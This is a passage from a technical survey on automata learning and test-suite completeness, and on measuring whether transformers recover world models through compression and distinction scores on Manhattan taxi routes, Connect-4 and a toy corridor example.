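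L# needs the same order of queries as TTT and Rivest and Schapire's method, kn² + n log m. In experiments with models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states, it used between kn and 4kn queries, or one to four for each frontier node. A version that chooses each symbol based on the previous answers was among the fastest on every model. But when Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the test sequences that stood in for equivalence queries, all the algorithms performed similarly, because testing took up most of the effort. They also cite a study in which researchers learned the interfaces of 134 of 202 software components at the chip-machine maker ASML within a time limit. The main obstacle was again checking the hypotheses.

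Size is the other obstacle. The prototype of L# handled machines with hundreds of states but failed on a controller with 3,410 states and 78 inputs, for which the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes. The taxi world of Vafa and colleagues has nearly 21 million states. Even if the eight compass directions were the only symbols, kn would be 168 million queries and kn² about 3.5 quadrillion.

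### Learning with advice

Better bookkeeping can reduce the number of queries only so far, because the learner has to single out one automaton among exponentially many. Fica and Otop therefore give the learner some knowledge in advance, as rules for rewriting sequences. A rule l → r means that replacing l with r anywhere in a sequence never changes the verdict.

For the three-room corridor, RLR → R and LRL → L are correct rules. A walker who goes right, left and right again ends up in the same room as one who goes right once, and if the first R hits the wall, both sequences are invalid. The learner shortens each sequence as far as the rules allow and checks whether it already has the answer for the shortened sequence. In the run above, this would have answered six of the 27 sequences, for example RRLR, which shortens to RR.

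The learner can also use the rules to refute a hypothesis without asking the teacher. For every rule, l and r must lead to the same state from every state of the hypothesis. In the first hypothesis, R leads from the start back to the start, while RLR leads to the rejecting state. R is known to be valid and RLR should have the same verdict, so RLR is a counterexample. This removes the need for one of the three equivalence queries. The second hypothesis is compatible with both rules, so the learner still needs the teacher to refute it.

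Fica and Otop saved the most queries on systems made of two independent automata, when the learner was advised that the order of moves in different automata doesn't matter. In one case, where automata with 28 and 33 states formed a system with 924, this advice cut membership queries from 3.7 million to 1.3 million and equivalence queries from 268 to four. The weaker advice that doing a certain action twice is the same as doing it once saved an average of 5 percent of membership queries and 15 percent of equivalence queries. In 16 of 100 cases, it slightly increased the number of membership queries because it led to less informative counterexamples.

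Advice given to the learner has to be true. For example, the rule that RL cancels out is false. A step right and a step left usually bring the walker back, but RL is invalid in room 3. A learner with this rule would shorten RRRL to RR, conclude that RRRL is valid, and never describe the far wall correctly.

### When some answers don't matter

So far the teacher has had a verdict on every sequence, but a tester may not need a verdict on all of them. For instance, Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovering a world doesn't cover what a model does after an invalid history. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, study a learner whose teacher can also answer "don't care". The learner looks for a separating automaton for two languages that have no sequence in common. Such an automaton accepts every sequence in the first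 language, rejects every sequence in the second, and may accept or reject any other sequence.

This freedom can make the automaton smaller. In an example from Laumen and colleagues, the first language contains all strings of a's and b's with an even number of each, and the second contains all strings of odd length. The minimal automaton for the first language has four states. Two states are enough to separate the languages, because an automaton that accepts exactly the even-length strings accepts all of the first language and rejects all of the second.

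"Don't care" answers also make the problem harder, because the Nerode classes no longer exist. Suppose the continuation x is valid after u and invalid after v, and the teacher doesn't care about it after w. If these are the only answers, w could share a state with u or with v, but u and v can't share a state with each other. "Could be in the same state" is therefore not transitive, so it isn't an equivalence relation, and the learner has to choose how to group the histories. Deciding whether a separating automaton with a given number of states exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases efficiently.

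Laumen and colleagues' algorithm keeps the tree and the basis of L# but chooses each candidate automaton with a constraint solver, a program that searches for an assignment satisfying a list of conditions. The solver looks for an automaton with n states that fits all answers so far. If none exists, the learner raises n by one. Otherwise, the learner asks the teacher whether the automaton separates the two languages. If it does not, the teacher returns a counterexample that rules it out. The first automaton to pass has the fewest states possible, since the solver has excluded every smaller one.

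On 1,900 benchmark problems built from random automata with 4 to 23 states, the algorithm solved 1,805 within 200 seconds each. An earlier algorithm based on L* solved 1,073. The solver took over 95 percent of the running time on most problems. In a second experiment, Laumen and colleagues learned short descriptions of bugs in control software, where the automaton had to accept the valid inputs that trigger a bug and reject the valid inputs that don't. In one case the new algorithm found an automaton with four states in 75 seconds, while an older method took over five hours and returned one with nine. Randomized tests replaced the teacher's check in this experiment, so a wrong automaton could pass if the tests missed its error. Laumen and colleagues say this is why the older method sometimes returned a smaller automaton than the new algorithm, which is meant to find a minimal one.

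Laumen and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates if the first language is regular, but their bound on the number of queries is exponential in the size of the automaton. Angluin considered a teacher adequate only if the learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries. Whether a teacher who may answer "don't care" is adequate in this sense is an open problem.

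## What a finite set of test sequences can prove

L* assumes a teacher that answers equivalence queries and never misses an error. No such teacher exists for a neural network, because nobody has a full description of which sequences it accepts. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, call the equivalence query an impossibility in practice. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N symbols, a system that agrees with the world on the first N symbols and differs afterwards will pass every test.

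A finite set of tests therefore proves equivalence only if we also assume something about the system, such as a limit on its number of states. A tester who will accept a low error rate can instead assume that the sequences that matter will resemble those tested.

### The combination lock

Edward Moore studied this problem in 1956 using thought experiments in which someone feeds symbols to a machine with hidden internals and watches its output. He showed that for any finite experiment on a machine, some different machine would have given the same output. To show how long a search might take, he described machines that, like combination locks, all behave alike until someone enters the right combination.

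The five-room corridor can be turned into such a lock by making one valid walk of 20 moves the secret. The locked corridor gives the same verdicts as the ordinary one, except that a walker who starts with exactly this walk enters the reject state on the twentieth move. There are 78,732 valid walks of 20 moves from room 3, and only a test that begins with the secret walk reveals the difference, so a tester who wants to be certain has to try them all. Adding two moves to the secret triples the number of walks to try.

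The locked corridor is a simple machine. Its minimal automaton has 26 states, the original six plus one for each stage of the secret walk before the last move.

### A complete suite for the corridor

Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) independently found a method, now called the W-method, that turns a limit on the number of states into a finite set of tests. Let the world's automaton have n states and the black box at most m, and write k for m − n, the number of extra states. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, state the recipe for DFAs. Each test joins three strings:

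- a history from a state cover, a set that includes the empty history and leads to every reachable state of the world's automaton,
- any string of at most k + 1 symbols,
- a suffix from a characterization set, which includes the empty suffix and a distinguishing suffix for every pair of inequivalent states.

For the corridor, the empty history, L, R, LL, RR and LLL form a state cover, and the empty suffix, L, R, LL and RR form a characterization set. If the box has no extra states, the middle string is empty, L or R. This gives 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 combinations, but many of them spell the same sequence, and 41 different ones remain. If the box shows a verdict after every move, 14 walks are enough to collect all 41 verdicts:

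| Walks | What the corridor does |
|---|---|
| LRLL, LRRR, RLLL, RLRR, LLRRR, RRLLL | valid throughout |
| LLRLL, RRLRR | invalid at the fifth move |
| RRRLL, RRRRR, LLLLLL, LLLLRR, LLLRLL, LLLRRR | invalid from the third move on |

A box with at most six states that passes these tests has the same language as the corridor. Because its answers match the corridor's, the six histories lead to six different states of the box, and it has no others. The suite also tries L and R after each history, and the suffixes identify the resulting state, which determines all twelve transitions.

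Kruger and colleagues prove the general case in two steps. First, the state cover leads to at least n different states of the box, so at most k are still missing. The shortest route to a missing state passes only through other missing states, so k moves beyond the state cover are enough to reach all of them. Second, one more symbol tests every transition. The suffixes don't need to separate all the box's states from each other. After any move, the box is in a state that one of the histories already tried also reaches. Both histories then have the same answers on the suffixes, so they lead to the same state of the corridor. The box and the corridor therefore agree on walks of any length.

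For the corridor with k extra states, the suite has 42 × 2^k − 1 different sequences:

| Extra states | Sequences | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 6 |
| 1 | 83 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,343 | 11 |
| 10 | 43,007 | 16 |
| 20 | 44,040,191 | 26 |

The 41-sequence suite can't detect the lock, because none of its tests is longer than six moves. The suite for 20 extra states is certain to detect it, because the locked corridor has 26 states. This suite is much larger than the list of 78,732 walks because it rules out every wrong automaton with up to 26 states, not just this kind of lock.

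In general, the suite's size is at most of order n² times the number of symbols raised to the power k + 1 (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*). Later methods often produce smaller suites in practice, but the W-method is optimal in the worst case. The exponential factor comes from the arbitrary strings in the middle of the tests, which a tester can't leave out without a further assumption.

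### How many states could a transformer have?

The W-method is useful only if m is close to n. Vaandrager and Melse point out that there is usually no sensible way to set such a limit for a black box, since each extra yes-or-no variable inside it can double its number of states. A transformer's activations consist of many numbers, each with many more than two possible values.

The number of states a transformer can have is limited in principle, because it reads a window of fixed length and only finitely many histories fit in that window. If it treated every history differently, it would have as many states as there are histories. An Othello game has up to 60 moves, each to one of 60 squares, so there are more than 10^100 move strings. With m that large, the complete suite would contain every string the network can read. Known results don't give a limit between this one and the size of the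 world. Testing the network can't supply one either, because a network with an undiscovered lock has behaved like one without a lock on every sequence tried so far.

Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on depth. They assume that every state of the box can be reached by a history from a chosen set, such as the state cover, followed by at most k symbols. The W-method is also complete under this assumption, because the second step of the proof above does not depend on the number of states. For the corridor with k = 10, the same 43,007 sequences now cover boxes with as many as 7,167 states instead of 16. They still miss the locked corridor, because the last stage before its trap is 19 moves from the start. A transformer can look back at any earlier move, so there is no obvious reason why its unusual behavior should begin within ten moves of a familiar position.

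Testers can also shrink the suite by assuming that some symbols don't matter. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine whose tea and espresso buttons do nothing in the learner's current automaton. If the suite allows for two extra states, leaving those buttons out of the middle strings cuts it from 112 tests to 12. But if espresso does work in some state the learner hasn't found, the smaller suite may miss it, and nobody can check this in advance for a black box. Kruger and colleagues therefore combine several restricted suites and favor the ones that have found errors before.

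### Testing a random sample

A tester who can accept a small error rate doesn't need a limit on the number of states. In the probably-approximately-correct (PAC) approach, whose use in automata learning Kruger and colleagues trace to Angluin, the tester draws N sequences independently from some distribution D and compares the verdicts.

Suppose that the model gives the wrong verdict on more than a share ε of the sequences in D. Each test then misses the error with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N tests miss it with a probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). To keep this at or below δ, it is enough to have

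N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For an error rate of 0.1 percent and a δ of 1 percent, N is 4,606. The formula doesn't include the number of states or the sequence length, so N is the same for the corridor and Manhattan.

A learner that proposes one automaton after another needs somewhat more tests, because each proposal is a new chance for a wrong automaton to pass. For the i-th proposal the tester can use

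N_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up. A wrong automaton then passes the i-th round with a probability of at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to at most δ over all rounds. With the same ε and δ, the third proposal needs 6,685 tests.

The guarantee is that a model with an error rate above ε on D would have failed with probability at least 1 − δ. It doesn't apply to sequences from another distribution. If D makes all valid walks of 20 moves equally likely, the locked corridor has an error rate of 1 in 78,732, far below 0.1 percent, and it passes 4,606 tests about 94 percent of the time. The guarantee still holds because the error rate is so low, but someone who walks the secret route every day meets the error on every walk. A taxi model that fails only after unusual detours can likewise pass a test on ordinary rides, and the tester learns little about how it will handle a road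 closure.

A larger sample makes the estimate for the distribution D more precise but doesn't extend it to other distributions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for valid sequences that lead a chess model into an error, but such a search can only prove a model wrong.

### Learning from examples alone

A related limit applies before any testing begins. A sequence model is trained on valid sequences and, unlike L*, can't query whether others are valid. E. Mark Gold studied this kind of learning in 1967. In his model, as described in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026), a learner receives an endless stream in which every sequence of the language eventually appears, and it proposes a language after each sequence. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some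 point on, it always proposes the correct one. Gold proved that no single learner can do this for every regular language.

Tickets are enough to show why. There is a ticket for each number of rides, plus an unlimited pass. Suppose a learner could identify all of them. An adversary first shows only sequences of at most one ride, over and over. These are all the sequences the one-ride ticket allows, so the learner must eventually propose that ticket. The adversary then adds a sequence of two rides and repeats the sequences seen so far until the learner proposes the two-ride ticket, then adds a sequence of three rides, and so on. The full stream contains every sequence the unlimited pass allows, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often and so never settles on the pass.

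A limit on the number of states helps here as it does in testing. If the automaton can have at most 12 states, tickets for more than ten rides are ruled out, so a sequence of eleven rides reveals the pass. There are only finitely many languages with at most s states, and Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can identify any language from a finite collection. The learner lists the candidates so that each language comes before those that strictly contain it, and always proposes the first one that contains every sequence seen so far. It never moves past the right language, because that language contains every sequence in the stream. It can't settle on an earlier language either, because each earlier language lacks some sequence of the right one, and that sequence will eventually appear.

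Labeled examples of invalid sequences also remove Gold's obstacle, since an invalid eleventh ride rules out the pass. But the computation can still be too hard. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest DFA consistent with a set of labeled examples is NP-hard. This is a case of the separating-automaton problem in which both languages are finite. A learner might avoid this difficulty by predicting whether sequences are valid without producing a small automaton, but Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that a fast method that did this for every DFA and every distribution would also break cryptographic systems such as RSA.

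These results concern the worst case and rely on automata built to be difficult. In *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word*, Cheng (2026) studies automata with n states and two symbols whose transitions are chosen at random. The learner receives random words of one fixed length, each labeled as accepted or rejected. To tell two hidden states apart, it needs to know how the same state responds to different continuations. In L*, the learner queries both continuations after the same history, but here each word gives the response to only one. Cheng shows that the learner can recover the average product of two such responses by comparing statistics for histories of one length with those for histories one symbol longer. From these products it reconstructs the states that the automaton keeps returning to.

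The method works in polynomial time for all but a vanishing share of the random automata, though the polynomial is enormous. In a basic version with words of length n, the number of examples in the first batch alone grows like n to the power 573,722. The guarantee also covers only random words of the length used in training, so a lock that opens for one word in a million could go undetected here too.

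### Valid sequences without all of them

Gold's learner must identify the language exactly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set a weaker requirement, generation in the limit, in which the learner must eventually produce only valid sequences it hasn't seen and never run out of them. Flammarion and colleagues report that some learner can do this for any countable collection of languages, provided it can check whether a given sequence belongs to a given language in the collection.

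A corridor that starts at room 1 may have any finite number of rooms from two upwards, or it may have no far end. By the argument with the tickets, no learner can identify every corridor in this family. But a learner can accept only the walks that stay within the rooms visited in the examples so far. If the corridor has a far end, this learner eventually accepts exactly the valid walks. In the endless corridor, it never accepts an invalid walk and can always produce infinitely many new valid ones, but at every stage it rejects some valid walks.

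A model is sound if it never produces an invalid continuation after a valid history, and complete if it accepts every valid continuation. Balogh and Jelasity test chess models only for soundness, arguing that models can't learn from samples to be both sound and complete. Gold's theorem supports this argument only for collections like the set of all regular languages. If the number of states has a known limit, a learner with enough memory can achieve both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's criterion is also weaker than soundness. A learner that only walks back and forth between rooms 1 and 2 meets the criterion but can't supply a next move for someone already in room 3.

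Flammarion and colleagues examine how much memory a learner needs for completeness when languages have at most s states and k symbols in the alphabet. A learner whose memory grows only polynomially with s and k can eventually settle on a language that contains no invalid sequences and omits only valid ones of at most 2s − 2 symbols. This is possible because two languages with at most s states that differ on a longer sequence differ on infinitely many. Evidence against a wrong proposal then keeps appearing in the stream, so the learner doesn't have to remember it. When the languages differ only on finitely many short sequences, the evidence may appear only once. To omit far fewer than k^s valid sequences, any learner needs memory that grows exponentially with s.

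The five-room corridor has six states, so 2s − 2 is 10, and the learner may leave out some of the 727 valid walks of up to ten moves but none of the longer ones. The taxi world has nearly 21 million states, so the limit is about 42 million symbols. No taxi ride is that long, so a learner could satisfy the guarantee and still leave out every ride a real taxi could make.

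## A test built on the boundary between states

A complete test suite for nearly 21 million taxi states would be too large to run, so Vafa and colleagues test a sample. They choose pairs of histories and compare the continuations the model accepts after each history with those the world allows.

Let V(q) be the set of non-empty continuations that are valid from the state q, and let A(s) be the set that the model accepts after the history s. Recovery, the complete agreement defined earlier, then means that

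A(s) = V(q) for every valid history s, where q is the state that s leads to.

By the earlier proof, this is equivalent to accepting exactly the valid next tokens after every valid history. The equivalence suggests the next-token test, which takes little compute and measures how often the model's top prediction is valid. But the test checks only the top token after each history and averages the results, while the condition must hold for every token after every valid history.

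### Right on 99 percent of boards

Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how misleading the average can be. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full. Getting four in a row has no effect. A move is the number of a column and is valid if that column isn't full, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

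Suppose a model ignores the history and gives each column a probability of 1/7. With n rows, there are (n + 1)^7 possible boards, and n^7 of them have no full column, so all of the model's predictions on them are valid. These boards make up 34 percent of the total for the usual six rows, 93 percent for 100 rows and 99.3 percent for 1,000 rows. With 1,000 rows, an average of 1,000 out of 1,001 predictions are valid across all boards. Yet the model accepts every sequence, so it has a single Nerode class, while the game with 1,000 rows has more than 10^21.

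The next move reveals little about the board because most boards are far from having a full column. With 1,000 rows, any two boards with fewer than 500 discs in every column allow the same continuations of up to 500 moves.

### Interior and boundary

Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode interior of two states q₁ and q₂ as the set of continuations that are valid from both. The boundary is the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, and whose shorter beginnings are all in the interior.

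In the five-room corridor, take room 3 as q₁ and room 2 as q₂:

| Length | Boundary sequences |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | LL |
| 3 | none |
| 4 | LRLL, RLLL |
| 5 | none |
| 6 | LRLRLL, LRRLLL, RLLRLL, RLRLLL, RRLLLL |

LLR also separates the rooms, but it isn't in the boundary because its prefix LL already separates them. The boundary is infinite because a walker can step back and forth any number of times before going left twice.

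The order of the states matters. With room 2 as q₁ and room 3 as q₂, the shortest boundary sequence is RRR, which takes the walker from room 2 to room 5 but runs into the wall from room 3. The boundary can also be empty in one order. If q₁ is a ticket with three rides left and q₂ is a ticket with five, every sequence that is valid from q₁ is also valid from q₂.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the definitions with two Connect-4 boards that allow the same next moves. The shortest boundary sequence for these boards has four moves and the longest has 30. (They also put the number of 29-move sequences in the interior at about 8.8 × 10^27. This can't be right, because seven columns allow only 7^29, or about 3.2 × 10^24, strings of that length.)

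### Precision, recall and the two scores

A model has boundaries too. For two histories s₁ and s₂, its boundary consists of the continuations that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂, and whose shorter beginnings it accepts after both. Write B for the world's boundary between q₁ and q₂, and B′ for the model's boundary between s₁ and s₂, where s₁ leads to q₁ and s₂ to q₂. A backslash means "in the first set but not in the second", ∩ means "in both sets", and vertical bars give the number of sequences in a set. Then

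recall = |B ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B|,

precision = |B′ ∩ (V(q₁) \ V(q₂))| / |B′|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Neither measure includes interior sequences, so a large interior can't inflate the result as it does in the next-token test.

The compression score uses pairs of different histories that lead to the same state. The world's boundary between them is empty, so recall is undefined, and any sequence in the model's boundary is an error. Precision is therefore 0 if the model's boundary contains any sequences. If it contains none, Vafa and colleagues set precision to 1.

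The distinction scores are precision and recall on pairs of histories that lead to different states. A perfect model scores 1 on all three measures.

### Two wrong models of the corridor

Suppose a model accepts both L and R after every history. It then accepts the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same room, so its compression score is 1. But it also accepts LL, LRLL and RLLL after a history that leads to room 2, where all three are invalid. For rooms 3 and 2, as for every other pair of rooms, its recall is 0 and its precision is 0 divided by 0.

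A second model tracks the walker correctly, except that it rejects R in room 3 if the walker has just come from room 4. It never accepts an invalid move, so it is sound and scores perfectly on the next-token test. However, it treats room 3 as two different states, depending on where the walker came from. It accepts R after LR, which enters room 3 from the left, but not after RL. The pair (LR, RL) therefore fails the compression test. In the order (RL, LR) the same pair passes, because the model accepts everything after LR that it accepts after RL.

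The split also affects how well the model separates room 3 from room 2. With L as the history for room 2 and continuations of up to five moves, the results are:

| History for room 3 | Model's boundary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR | LL, LRLL, RLLL, RRLR | 3/4 | 1 |
| RL | LL, LRLL | 1 | 2/3 |

The false entry is RRLR. From room 2, this walk goes to rooms 3 and 4 and then back to room 3, where the model wrongly rejects the final R. After the history RL, the model rejects the first move of RLLL and so misses a real difference.

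Ordinary training doesn't prevent splits of this kind. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that a transformer has no inherent incentive to compress a history into a summary, because it can look up any past token. They add a second training objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token.

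Compression compares the model only with itself, so two histories can also pass if the model gives both the same wrong continuations. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found this in a taxi model they trained for *World Modeling in Transformers*. After 200 of 300,000 training steps, the model had a compression score of 0.404, although only 1.8 percent of the rides it generated stayed on the map. The researchers conclude that a high score is informative only if the model also does reasonably well at the task.

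### Estimating the scores

Nobody can list every continuation that a transformer accepts, so Vafa and colleagues estimate the scores from samples. For the taxi models, the compression test goes as follows:

1. Choose a state, meaning a current intersection and a destination, at random.
2. Choose a length and walk that many random steps backwards from the intersection, twice. This gives two histories that end in the chosen state.
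3. Generate 30 complete continuations with the model after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01.
4. Check that every token of every continuation also has a probability above 0.01 after the second history. If a single token doesn't, the pair fails.

The score is an upper bound, since 30 continuations can miss a disagreement. If the model produces a violating continuation 10 percent of the time, the chance that all 30 samples miss it is about 4 percent. If it produces one 1 percent of the time, the chance is 74 percent. For the model trained on shortest paths, the number of samples made little difference. The score was 0.14 with ten samples and 0.10 with 30, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03.

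The two histories always have the same length. A model that treats an intersection differently after 20 moves than after 60 can therefore pass, even though the length of the ride doesn't affect which turns are legal.

For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues choose two different states and build the world's boundary from continuations of five moves. They report similar results with larger limits. To estimate the model's boundary, they again sample 30 continuations.

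This limit on length brings back the problem that the boundary was meant to solve. Two positions on a 1,000-row Connect-4 board with half-empty columns have a boundary, but no sequence of five moves belongs to it. Similarly, two taxis at the same intersection with different, distant destinations have the same valid continuations for the next five moves, because only the end token separates them. When states are chosen at random, only about one pair in 4,600 shares an intersection, so a sample of 1,000 pairs will usually contain none. A high distinction score on the taxi data therefore shows that a model distinguishes intersections, but gives almost no evidence on whether it distinguishes destinations at the same intersection. The compression test does cover destinations, because its continuations run to the end of the ride.

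The compression score also depends on the length of the continuations compared. The model trained on random walks scored 100 percent when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, but 50 percent when they compared complete continuations.

Vafa and colleagues adapt the procedure to each world. For Othello, they need positions that at least two different games reach, so they simulate 1,000 games and choose from the positions that qualify. For the logic puzzles, they test large language models whose token probabilities aren't available, so they ask the models directly whether a further statement is valid.

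### How strict the compression test is

A single violation among 30 continuations fails the pair. Suppose each continuation has 50 tokens, so that a pair has to get through 1,500 tokens, and suppose the chance that the two histories disagree on a token is 0.0005. Then the share of pairs that pass is

(1 − 0.0005)^1500 ≈ 0.47.

A model that agrees with itself on 99.95 percent of tokens would score below one half. For 95 percent of pairs to pass, the chance of disagreement per token would have to fall to about one in 29,000.

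This illustration assumes that disagreements are independent. In a real model they probably cluster in certain places or after certain histories. At the same average rate of disagreement, more pairs would then pass, because the disagreements would fall in fewer of them.

The length of 50 tokens is realistic. Beckmann and colleagues reran the test on Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model with two fixed 12-move histories at each of 60 intersections. They changed only the destination, and the median continuation ranged from 17 to 86 moves. In the illustration, a constant rate of 0.0005 would give scores of 0.77 and 0.28 for these lengths. The measured scores varied more widely:

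| Moves to the destination | Median continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

Length alone can't explain this, because the continuations grow by only 13 moves between the second and third rows, while the rate of illegal moves rises more than thirtyfold. The test is strict, and it also uses rides on which the model makes more mistakes.

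Strictness suits the definition of recovery, which allows no exceptions, but it makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. A pair with one bad token in 1,500 counts the same as a pair that disagrees from the first move, so a score of 0.5 could come from a model that gets half of the states badly wrong or from one that makes a rare slip almost anywhere.

### The choice of threshold

In their definition of recovery, Vafa and colleagues treat a token as accepted if its probability is above zero. A trained network gives every token a positive probability, so it would accept everything. A higher threshold solves this but affects the result. Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is "ad hoc" and propose a way to search for errors without one.

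A threshold test can mistake an unlikely move for an invalid one. If the walkers in the training data go left from room 3 in 199 cases out of 200, a model that predicts them perfectly gives R a probability of 0.005. A test with a threshold of 0.01 wrongly counts that model as rejecting R. Balogh and Jelasity point out that the same happens in chess, where a model trained on strong games can't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A taxi that always takes the shortest path never makes certain legal turns, so even an ideal predictor of its rides would fail to recover the map.

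A threshold also makes the result depend on which side of it each probability falls, not on how far apart the probabilities are. With a threshold of 0.01, the test records a violation if a token has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, but it records agreement if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.011.

Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds. For the model trained on random walks, they found:

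| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

These runs used smaller samples than the main test, so the score of 0.46 at the standard threshold differs slightly from the 0.50 above. As the threshold falls, the model accepts more tokens and becomes more like the corridor model that always allows both moves, so its compression rises and its recall falls sharply.

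Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model's world model is incoherent at every threshold. This is strictly true, since no row of the table is perfect, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.0001, the random-walk model compresses 79 percent of pairs and still makes nearly all the right distinctions, so its failure is much milder than it appears from the 46 percent figure. They tested no thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.000001, so an even better compromise may exist. The threshold matters less for the two models trained on shortest paths, one of them with simulated traffic. No threshold raised their distinction precision above 0.48 or their recall above 0.34.

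They also tried two other rules for accepting a token. One accepts the k most probable tokens. This doesn't suit a world where the number of legal moves varies, because with k = 2 even a perfect model has to accept an illegal turn wherever only one turn is legal. The other accepts the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With p = 0.999, the random-walk model scored 0.73 for compression and 1.00 for both distinction measures. Under these rules it was again the best of the three models but fell short of a perfect score.

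The threshold can also vary with the prediction. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) develops such a rule for generating text. It lowers a fixed threshold ε when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The new threshold is the smaller of ε and √ε · exp(−h), where h is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its spread. If N tokens are equally likely, exp(−h) is 1/N. With ε = 0.01, the threshold drops only when the prediction is more spread out than a uniform prediction over ten tokens. A taxi model chooses among eight directions and the end token, so its threshold stays at 0.01. The rule also leaves the threshold unchanged when one move is far more likely than the others, as with the walkers in room 3.

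*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) computes the two scores from a model's activations instead of its outputs. For two prompts that lead to the same state, the compression score is the number of neurons that both prompts activate divided by the number that at least one activates. A matching distinction score covers prompts that lead to different states. The paper reports averages close to 1 for transformers that write out intermediate steps. These scores don't depend on which tokens the model accepts. However, two histories can activate different neurons and still have exactly the same continuations, so a model could score poorly and still have recovered the state of its world.

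## Results on street maps, logic puzzles and planning

Vafa and colleagues took the rides for their main experiment from a public log of New York taxi trips in early 2014, but they used only the pickup and drop-off points. After discarding duplicates and rides outside Manhattan, they had about 3.4 million. They moved both ends of each ride to the nearest of the 4,580 intersections on their map and computed routes along its 9,846 streets, so the turns come from an algorithm and not from drivers. They made three sets of routes, one of which doesn't use the log at all:

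| Set | How the routes arise | Routes | Tokens | Parameters of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | shortest route between the two ends of a ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million |
| Shortest paths with traffic | the same, under 50 simulated traffic patterns | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | random start, then up to 100 random legal turns | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion |

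A traffic pattern lengthens each street by a random amount that, on average, equals the street's original length. For each set, Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large transformer with the GPT-2 architecture and analyzed the one that predicted held-out routes better.

All three models are good at giving directions. For pairs of origin and destination that did not occur in training, 96 to 99 percent of their routes were valid. Of the routes from the shortest-path model, 97 percent were the true shortest path. The scores at a threshold of 0.01 were:

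| Model | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models seem to have nearly recovered the map by two measures, but not by the compression test. Their next-token scores round to 100 percent, although none is perfect. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts the current intersection from the last layer's activations, is right in more than 90 percent of cases. But the random-walk model fails the compression test for half of the states, and the other two models fail it for at least 90 percent.

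### Why the choice of routes matters

Only the random-walk model does well on distinction, largely because of its training data. Random walks take every exit from an intersection, and a typical intersection has two, so the model gives each exit a probability far above the threshold. The shortest-path model rejects legal turns that shortest paths rarely take. Its recall is low because the continuations that separate two states often use those turns.

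The test histories also suit the random-walk model, because they are random walks themselves. A random walk may circle a block twice, which no shortest path does, so the other two models must continue rides unlike any in their training data.

The random-walk model's better results more likely come from varied routes than from more data, although only a comparison with equal amounts of data could confirm this. It had 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model, but more data alone doesn't seem to help. The model trained with simulated traffic had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model and was as large as the random-walk model, yet it scored only 0.05 on compression. Traffic adds alternative routes between the same two points, but they are all efficient.

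Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-path model's compression was worse at intersections with more two-way streets. This may be because a shortest path never doubles back. The model may therefore reject a legal U-turn into the two-way street the taxi has just used, so its answer would depend on how the taxi reached the intersection. The corridor model that rejected R in room 3 after a move from room 4 had the same fault.

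### Drawing the map that a model implies

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each model's directions. They chose 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination and had the model generate a route for each. Their algorithm begins with the intersections in their real positions and no streets. It follows each route from its origin and handles every direction as follows:

1. If the map already has a street leaving the current intersection in this direction, follow it.
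2. If not, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on the route.
3. If there is room and the real city has a street in this direction, add it and follow it.
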